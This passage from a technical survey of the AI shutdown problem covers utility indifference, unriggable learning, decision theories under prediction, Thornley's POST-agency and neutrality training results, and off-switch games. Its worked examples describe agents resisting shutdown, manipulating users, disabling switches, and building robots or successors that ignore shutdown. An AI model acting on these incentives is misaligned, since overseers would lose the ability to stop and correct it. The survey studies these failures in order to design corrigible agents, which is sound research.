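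For shutdown, X would be a press of the button, and the agent would maximise I_Y U_S + (1 − I_Y) U_N. This fails when people press the button because of what the agent has done. Suppose the default policy is to do nothing, the agent starts demolishing the wrong building, and the programmers press the button. They would have had no reason to press it if the agent had done nothing, so I_Y is close to 0 and the agent keeps demolishing. The press would work if the default policy made the same mistake, but the designers would have to foresee that mistake.

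The chatbot example has a similar flaw. If the default is not to manipulate, the request that counts always matches the user's values, so the chatbot gains nothing by manipulating the user. But if it has already manipulated the user, this criterion requires it to do the opposite of what the user asks.

Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the policy counterfactual is unsuitable for giving people control in the actual world. For that they offer a "causal counterfactual", which resembles Taylor's die. The reward depends on rare events that the agent cannot influence, such as the random human ID checks. If the agent sees that X is certain to hold, it will maximise the reward meant for X.

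### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

An agent that learns its goal from people faces a similar problem, because it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two levels of protection against this. A learning process ρ assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R, given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations.

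The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

E^π[Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R],

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the interaction onwards. It is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η that assigns reward functions to possible environments μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

In an uninfluenceable process, the history matters only as evidence about a fact that the agent cannot change.

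In their example, a child asks one parent for career advice and becomes a banker or a doctor, whichever that parent says. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.

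Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is false. This matters for shutdown because the chatbot's manipulation reverses which users ask it to stop but leaves the overall chance of a request at 1/2. If the chatbot received more reward from users who dislike the conversation, it would gain by manipulating them all. Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example in which a chess program can swap its goal for its opponent's before a coin flip decides which side it plays. The swap leaves the chance of each goal at 1/2, but the program makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

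As a partial converse, any unriggable process can be matched by an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the constructed one may use strange reward functions. In the child's case, two parents who both say "banker" correspond to a reward function of 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the chess program's swap is harmless.

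Riggable processes can lead an agent to refuse to learn. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world where reaching some money gives a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching a stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor's, and each step subtracts 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The ordinary agent never asked. Without an answer, it weighted the two careers equally, so it went straight for the money, expecting ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct reward function, the doctor's, it scored −0.1. A second agent used the answer it would have received under a default policy of asking the mother. It went to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

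This second agent uses the policy-level reading, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward function that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can write its own note, but that note gives no information about what people would have written. The same feature makes the policy-level reading less useful for correction. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance.

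### A human who predicts the agent

So far, the human has responded to the agent's actions. Programmers could also read the agent's code, predict what it will do, and act on the prediction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how to represent such cases. A mechanised causal graph gives every variable a second variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the original variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, D̃. If the prediction depends on the rule, an arrow runs from D̃ to the prediction's mechanism. No arrow runs from the action to the prediction.

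MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to distinguish three decision theories, which apply the three readings of "if" to the agent's own choice:

- Evidential decision theory conditions on the action: E[U | D=d, observations].
- Causal decision theory intervenes on the action: E[U | do(D=d), observations].
- Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule and does not condition on observations: E[U | do(D̃=d̃)].

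Suppose a risky shortcut raises the value of a task from 10 to 12. The programmers predict with 90% accuracy whether the agent will take the shortcut, and they press the button if they expect it to. Pressing the button reduces the value to 0. Conditioning on the action gives 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 for taking the shortcut and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for avoiding it, so the agent avoids it. Intervening on the rule gives the same values. Intervening on the action doesn't change the prediction, so the chance of a press is some fixed p whatever the agent does. The shortcut is then worth 12(1 − p) and avoiding it is worth 10(1 − p), so the agent takes the shortcut if p < 1.

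If the agent sees before choosing that nobody has pressed the button, conditioning on the action also favours the shortcut, by 12 to 10. Only the agent that evaluates rules still avoids the shortcut, provided the programmers predicted what it would do on seeing an unpressed button.

The intervention do(H=1) cuts the link from the prediction to the request, and all three agents then take the shortcut. For the agent that evaluates rules, this changes if programmers who expect the shortcut also halve the agent's budget, which halves the value of the task. Conditional on no press, the prediction must have been favourable, so the shortcut is worth 12 and avoiding it is worth 10. Under do(H=1), the prediction may still be unfavourable, so the shortcut is worth 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.6 and avoiding it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. The agent then avoids the shortcut, but it would also gain from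 any rule that merely looked harmless to the programmers. As in Taylor's second problem, fixing the request leaves the agent with a reason to influence the people who make it.

Prediction also undermines the policy counterfactual. The proof that Y is unriggable assumes that the starting conditions have the same probabilities whatever policy the agent follows, which is false if those conditions include a prediction of the policy. Replacing only the agent's actions with default ones doesn't change the prediction or any press it causes, so the agent's real rule can still affect the chance of Y. Replacing the decision rule also changes the prediction, which makes Y unriggable again, but then a press no longer counts if the programmers made it because they correctly foresaw the agent's behaviour.

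| Reading | Incentive removed | Incentive left |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: the cases in which no request comes | To pay for a change in the chance of a request when the change carries no news about the task | To arrange for a request whenever the task goes badly; to build successors that ignore requests |
| Causal: an intervention sets the request | To cause, block or rig the request; to build successors that ignore it | To bet that requests are unrelated to people's wishes; to stop people from using other means of shutdown |
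| Policy-level: the request under a default policy | To influence the request that counts, if nobody predicts the agent's policy | To carry on after an actual request that the agent's own conduct provoked |

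## Definitions by preference: neutrality about when shutdown comes

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, starts from the behaviour that designers want and asks which preferences could produce it, whereas indifference methods change what an agent maximises or how it evaluates its plans. The agent must shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley later proposed an agent that has preferences about what it achieves in a given time but none about how long it runs.

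### Why ordinary preferences lead to interference

Thornley's three theorems concern preferences over trajectories and lotteries. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions up to the agent's shutdown. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, based on the agent's beliefs. An agent "weakly prefers" one option to another if it prefers the first or is indifferent between the two.

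| Premise | What it requires | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's weak preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available. | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | For any X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y or Y to X. | 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives. | 1 |
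| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button. | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | The agent is indifferent to shifts of probability between parts of a lottery that it ranks equally. | 1 |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X (with Y otherwise) to a lower one. | 1 |
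| Pareto Indifference | The agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. | 3 |
| Patience | The agent will give up some utility now for enough utility later, and will refuse extra utility now if it costs enough later. | 3 |

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press, and a press shuts the agent down at once. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers a press. The proof uses Backward Induction to treat each action as a lottery over the same two outcomes, and the two indifference premises to remove any other difference between the actions. Better Chances then implies that the agent chooses the action that makes its preferred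 outcome most likely.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem shows that, under its premises, an agent can rarely lack such a preference. If the agent lacks a preference between X and Y, anything better than one is also better than the other, and anything worse than one is also worse than the other. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. There are 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In at least 30 pairs, then, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

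The third theorem concerns what the agent will pay. Take a trajectory ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, where i and j are the utilities at two steps and a, b and c are the sequences of utilities around them. Patience holds for positive numbers e, k and l if the agent prefers ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to this trajectory, and prefers this trajectory to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩. Thornley proves that at least one of the following is then true:

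- The agent prefers ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, so it will give up e to avoid shutdown.
- The agent prefers ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩, so it will give up e to bring shutdown about.

Completeness requires the agent to rank the original trajectory against early shutdown, and Transitivity extends this ranking to options in which the agent gives up more to avoid shutdown. For example, suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and sees no value in an extra step without discoveries. This agent will give up the 50 facts to avoid shutdown before the second step. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

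To avoid these results, a designer has to make the agent violate a premise. An agent that violates Backward Induction does not think one step ahead, and one that violates Better Chances cannot act sensibly under uncertainty. An agent trained to dislike tampering with the button violates the premise about attempted manipulation, but it may learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering its trainers tested, or may dislike tampering too weakly to resist a large temptation. Thornley notes that agents with Armstrong's compensating term violate Option Set Independence. That leaves Completeness as the main candidate.

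### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options even after one of them improves. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of somebody who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No assignment of a single number to each flavour can represent this pattern. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

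The proposed condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down after the same length of time.
2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair in which it shuts down after different lengths of time.

Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown, because outside training a competent agent never faces a choice between options whose lengths are certain. Every option leaves some chance of each length, since an agent that gave a length zero probability could never revise that probability, whatever evidence it saw. The agent therefore chooses between lotteries that give positive probability to the same lengths, which Thornley calls same-length lotteries even when the probabilities differ greatly. With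 three further conditions on rational choice, POST implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

The next premise is that an agent will not pay to shift probability between outcomes among which it has no preference. A customer with no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel will not bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the spin. Together, these conditions imply Neutrality, which states that the agent always chooses X over Y if

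- X and Y give positive probability to the same lengths,
- for at least one of these lengths, the agent prefers X to Y given that length, and
- for every one of them, it weakly prefers X to Y given that length.

This follows from comparing the two lotteries length by length. Moving from X to Y makes the outcome worse for at least one length and better for none. The only other effect is to shift probability between lengths, and the agent does not value that shift, so it will not accept the loss.

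Thornley gives the example of a misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips and may shut down after one step or two. If it resists shutdown, it gives up one paperclip at the first step but raises the chance of a second step from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Action | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Chance of two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
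| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing it. A neutral agent compares the actions separately in each column, where the length is the same. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 in one column and 3 rather than 2 in the other, so the neutral agent allows it.

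This kind of reasoning is usually a mistake when an action changes the probabilities. Suppose a stranger demands $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the windscreen is broken or intact afterwards, the owner would rather not have paid, yet paying is sensible if it makes damage much less likely. Thornley answers that the owner prefers an intact windscreen to a broken one, whereas the neutral agent does not prefer a longer run to a shorter one.

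The argument from neutrality applies only when resisting shutdown would leave the agent worse off at one trajectory length and no better off at any other. Thornley expects this to be almost always true, because resources used for resistance cannot also go directly towards the goal. When there are more than two options, the argument also assumes that the agent never chooses an option it ranks below another available one.

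Neutrality alone says nothing about many ordinary decisions. Suppose one action earns the user $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 later. The first is better if the agent shuts down early and the second if it does not. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where the sum runs over the possible lengths l, and u_l(X_l) is the expected utility of X given length l. The proof assumes that preferences within each length satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and adds conditions that put the different lengths on a common scale. The investment now wins, because 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. Designers can also give some lengths more weight than others. The agent then acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect how likely each length is.

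The compensated agent of Soares and colleagues plans as if no shutdown request will come. A neutral agent can instead take early shutdown into account, and so avoid investments that will probably never produce a return, without trying to change the chance of shutdown.

### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, by Thornley and several coauthors, proposed a training method and tested it on simple agents in a single gridworld, a small maze of square cells. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks and a language model. Their agents collect coins before a scheduled shutdown, which they can postpone by entering a cell with a button. In one example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 without the button and a coin worth 4 with it.

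The agent plays the same maze repeatedly without remembering which lengths it chose before. The reward for a coin of value c in round i is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect at its chosen length. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths and the agent chose the longer one in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, the best coin is worth 0.9 if it chooses the longer length again and about 1.11 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random. Dividing by m makes the best result at each length equally rewarding. The earlier paper proved that every optimal policy under this reward chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at each.

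Cullen and colleagues scored neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths. They scored usefulness by the expected share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. They trained the networks on 976 mazes for 100 million steps and tested them on 200 new mazes. They trained the language model on 400 written descriptions of similar choices.

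| Trained agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, PPO algorithm | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, A2C algorithm | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The networks were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful by this measure than networks trained with an ordinary reward for coins. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice reduced overfitting. However, the measure does not count what an agent loses by choosing the shorter length. In the example maze, a perfectly useful and neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an agent that always presses the button collects 4.

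The results show that the method can teach agents to choose at random between known lengths, even in new mazes. The two scores do not measure whether an agent would refuse to give up reward for a better chance of staying on. The claim that it would refuse still depends on Thornley's argument from POST to Neutrality, including the assumption that competent agents never regard a length as impossible.

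### Whether the preferences would last

Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the agent owns A+, an improved version of A, and has no preference between B and either version of A. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A. An agent that foresaw such losses might complete its own preferences to prevent them. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and keep to it, for example by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes present choices depend on the past. An engineer only needs the behaviour to be possible, though training still has to produce it.

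Neutral agents also violate Independence, the axiom that mixing the same third lottery into two options does not change their ranking. This exposes them to other money pumps, and Thornley accepts that it could give them a reason to modify themselves. He replies that self-modification is difficult and takes resources, and that a neutral agent would do it in the way that uses the fewest resources, probably without hiding it. People could then notice and shut the agent down. This reply is weaker than the first because it depends on how hard self-modification and concealment are.

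Further training is a more direct threat to neutrality, because an ordinary reward gives the agent no incentive to keep choosing at random. Developers would therefore have to keep training and testing for neutrality. If an agent can observe everything relevant to its reward, at least one optimal policy involves no random choice, so Thornley's method hides the agent's earlier choices from it.

### Where neutral agents still resist or take risks

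Resistance can also be attractive at a particular length because the agent may take surviving as evidence that it is powerful. Suppose that, given this evidence, the paperclip agent expects to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. Allowing shutdown still gives 1 and 3, and resisting now gives 0 and 10. Neutrality does not settle the choice, and with equal weights Neutrality+ favours resistance by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. If that evidence is worth 11 paperclips, the agent will make only the feeble attempt, which in Thornley's example raises its chance of a second step from 0.1 to 0.1001.

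A similar problem arises when the agent can commit itself in advance. Suppose the agent has already earned $2, and a coin toss decides whether the third step will be worth $0 or $3. If the result is $3, people will probably shut the agent down before that step. The agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only in that case. Thornley calculates that the robot raises expected earnings, given that the agent reaches the third step, from $2.50 to about $3.33. Expected earnings given early shutdown stay at $2, so the neutral agent builds the robot if it is free. The conditional reading of "if" is again at fault, since the agent gains by making longer runs coincide with good luck.

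Thornley argues that the cost of such commitments will usually prevent them. If the robot costs $1, the neutral agent does not build it. But with equal weights, it builds the robot at any price below about $0.42, so the safeguard depends on how much it costs an agent to commit itself.

Neutral agents are also reckless about provoking shutdown. In another of Thornley's cases, stealing earns the user $2 at the first step and honest work earns $1. Either way, the agent will earn another $100 if it keeps running, but the chance of early shutdown is 0.99 after stealing and 0.01 after working. The expected value is $100 for honest work and $3 for stealing. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns more if shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) and more if the agent keeps running ($102 rather than $101). Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike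 theft. That works for mistakes that people notice in time and can reverse, but a single reckless act may do lasting harm.

### Losing the button, and the criteria of 2015

The same neutrality allows the agent to carelessly block its shutdown button. It might build a paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley recommends several independent means of shutdown, so that the agent is unlikely to block all of them by accident. But the agent will not sacrifice any of its task's value to maintain them. If repairing the button's worn wiring lowers that value at every trajectory length and only makes shutdown more likely, Neutrality requires the agent to leave the wiring alone.

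Thornley's agent can still protect itself from damage, because its trajectories end with a specific shutdown signal. A robot that waits for traffic to pass is not giving anything up to change when the signal arrives. But if people cut its power without sending the signal, the agent would treat this as damage too and could have a reason to prevent it. Designers would therefore have to define the signal to include every method people might use to shut the agent down.

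Of the four informal criteria from 2015, the definition mainly covers tolerance of shutdown. It covers manipulation only where the agent would have to give something up to change when shutdown comes, so an agent may still deceive people to make more paperclips. It does not cover repair. Thornley argues that successor agents will be neutral too, because an agent can most easily create helpers by copying itself, but POST doesn't require helpers to be copies. Designers could add a preference for helpers that obey, and no compensating term would cancel that preference. The definition also doesn't require the agent to welcome other changes to its goals, although people can retrain it once it has shut down.

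### Restricting the problem, or ranking shutdown first

Thorstad accepts most of Thornley's premises for the sake of argument but restates the problem so that it applies only in specified circumstances C and replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request. In C, the agent must shut down when somebody requests it and must not try to prevent such requests. It must otherwise pursue its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, C is the set of circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

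This restatement makes the theorems less alarming. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, so an agent that seeks shutdown no longer fails. Neither does an agent that resists only harmless interruptions. Showing that the restated problem is hard would require evidence that agents prefer to keep running even when this leads to catastrophe. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. The coins that a neutral agent gives up in the example maze are a small instance of such a loss. Restricting the problem to catastrophic cases also has a drawback, because people may want to stop an agent before they know whether its actions would be catastrophic.

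*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses incomplete preferences for a different purpose. In its model, a robot learns what a human wants from the human's choices. A person who must choose between options she can't compare may choose differently each time, and a robot that assumes her preferences are complete will then treat her as irrational. The robot therefore has to allow for incomplete preferences in the human, whereas Thornley gives the agent itself incomplete preferences.

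Benavoli and colleagues first assume that the value of following the shutdown instruction and the value of the task are independent and add up. From this, they rederive Thornley's difficulty. Their solution makes the value of shutdown depend on what the human has asked for and gives her instruction absolute priority over the task, so if she asks for shutdown, complying is better than evading, however much the task is worth. Ordinary utilities cannot express this priority because they are Archimedean, meaning that enough of a smaller good eventually outweighs a larger one.

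Absolute priority determines what the robot does once the instruction arrives, but its effect on earlier behaviour depends on what is given priority. If only compliance has priority, a robot that is certain to comply with any instruction will discourage a shutdown request whenever doing so helps the task. If the reliability of shutdown has priority, the robot will accept any loss to the task for even a tiny increase in reliability, an excess that Soares and colleagues warned against.

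## Deference as an equilibrium in off-switch games

An agent may also accept shutdown because it expects the human to know better than it does. In game-theoretic work, this deference follows from the agent's uncertainty about what the human wants. The work builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a robot play a game with a shared reward function that only the human knows. The robot has to infer the reward from what the human does, so it treats a press of the off switch as evidence that stopping is better. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own policy.

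### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U_a. She knows U_a, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- Act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth U_a.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
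- Announce its plan and wait, which is worth U_a if the human lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility. If she always decides correctly, she lets the robot go ahead exactly when U_a ≥ 0, so waiting is worth max(U_a, 0). That is at least U_a and at least 0 whatever U_a turns out to be, and the same must hold on average:

E[max(U_a, 0)] ≥ max(E[U_a], 0).

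Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and switching off gives 0. A human who makes no mistakes allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8.

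The robot gains from waiting only because the human's decision depends on U_a. If the switch shut the robot down at random with probability 0.2, waiting would give 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose the human is right with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting gives 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p) = p − 0.2, which exceeds the 0.6 from acting only if p > 0.8. More generally, if the action is good with probability q ≥ ½, waiting gives p + q − 1 and acting gives 2q − 1. The robot defers only if p > q, that is, if the human is more likely to be right than the robot's best guess.

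This can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also derive a formula for the gain from waiting when the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU_a] − |μ| P(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, as a function of U_a, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

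A robot that knows nothing about the human's preferences cannot tell which actions are worth proposing, so maximizing its uncertainty is a poor design goal, even though the formula may suggest it. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human gained most when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made the robot more deferential but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

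*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes the assumption of normal distributions and models a human who sometimes errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. The robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probabilities that the human decides correctly when it is good and when it is bad.

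The last two matter for safety. In the worked case, the robot gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by acting without waiting for the human. If a cautious human stops every bad action but also 30% of good ones, waiting for her gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the robot bypasses her. If another human approves every good action and stops only one bad action in ten, waiting gives 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.62, so the robot defers, even though this human allows most of the bad actions that the cautious one would stop.

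The robot's attitude to risk also matters once the human can err. With a perfect human, waiting does at least as well as the alternatives in every case, so almost any reasonable decision rule permits it. With p = 0.9, waiting leads to +1 with probability 0.72 and to −1 with probability 0.02. Its expected utility is 0.7, which is still higher than that of acting. But a robot that cared only about the chance of +1 would act, because 0.8 is more than 0.72, and a robot that cared only about the worst outcome would switch itself off. The derivation therefore assumes that the robot maximises the human's expected utility, as well as that it has suitable beliefs.

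### Fully updated deference

The robot's uncertainty should shrink as it learns. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the human's preferences from them, and decides each time whether to obey. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human always gives the best order. If the human sometimes errs, a robot whose estimate converges on her true preferences eventually obeys only the orders that are best for her.

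Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it can from the human, her instructions give it no new information, and it has no further reason to follow them. In the worked case, a robot that thinks the action is good with probability 0.8 defers to a human who is right 90% of the time, because waiting has an expected payoff of 0.7 and acting has 0.6. If the robot then watches her handle similar tasks and becomes 95% confident that the action is good, waiting gives 0.85 and acting gives 0.9, so it stops deferring, even though the human is as reliable as before.

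If a confident robot stops deferring to the human, she is better off on average when its confidence is justified, but she loses the off switch when she needs it if that confidence is misplaced. Even if the human never makes mistakes, a robot that is certain about U_a has no strict incentive to defer. Waiting for her is exactly as good as its best alternative, so the slightest doubt about her judgement is enough to end deference.

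The robot may also stop deferring before it has learned anything, because uncertainty gives it a reason to seek information, and it defers only while the human is the best source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about U_a. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot could study the human's past choices and learn with 95% accuracy whether the action is good, but she would make her decision before it could finish. Waiting for her gives 0.7, while disabling the switch and finishing the study gives 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75.

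### Errors in the agent's model

In the examples so far, the robot's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when the programmers make a mistake in the robot's reward function. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on her preferences. The programmers write the reward function correctly with probability 0.9. Otherwise they make a sign error, and the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

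The faulty robot rates the risky action above the safe one whatever the human's preferences are, so her orders cannot change its choice. In 5% of cases, it chooses the risky action when the true result is −50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so her expected payoff from running the robot is negative whatever orders she gives.

Giving the robot a shutdown action does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to use it, but hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command does. The human can order the safe action and then order shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. However, if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the command does not work, the faulty version takes that route and the human again expects to lose by playing.

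Carey concludes that the earlier theorems cannot replace a working shutdown button, because they assume the robot's prior and reward function are free of the errors the button is meant to guard against. A better system would obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that the programmers implemented one small, verified module correctly.

Milli and colleagues also considered faulty models. In their simulations, a robot whose model omitted some of what the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model included irrelevant features erred towards obedience. They proposed that a robot should obey every order for an initial period and check whether its model would have led it to follow them. If not, it should keep obeying. Carey objects that a system built to cope with some kinds of error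 is still incorrigible when it has other kinds. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being about whether treating shutdown as evidence about reward is a feature or a bug in such agents.

A more recent version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), supports the emphasis on uncertainty. It proves that, when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her utilities. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however. The faulty robot in Carey's game is also uncertain about the human's preferences, but it has ruled out her actual ones.

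### Private information

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side observe something that the other cannot. Both sides are rational and want the same outcome, and asking carries no penalty.

In their first example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0.

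If the assistant always asks, the user does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user again allows it only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best the two can do, and it requires the assistant to bypass the user half of the time.

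Deference is safe at one extreme. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always defer. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, some optimal pair has it never defer. It would be natural to expect that giving the human more information always moves the assistant towards deference, but a second example shows otherwise. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, with these payoffs:

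| Version | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. The user then allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which she should block only on version 1.0. The average is then (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. Always asking would give at most 7/6, because the user could not tell which type of code she was approving. When the assistant asks only about type B, she can infer the type from the request. Her better information lets her make good use of that signal, but the assistant can send it only by running type A without asking.

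Letting the human and the assistant communicate first does not reliably fix this. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, always deferring is again optimal. But when the set of messages is limited, Garber and colleagues show that adding one message can take the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring. These results concern optimal play, so an assistant that does not defer in these examples is still serving its user well. However, they show that a designer who wants deference for its own sake cannot get it just by making the human better informed.

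### The Oversight Game

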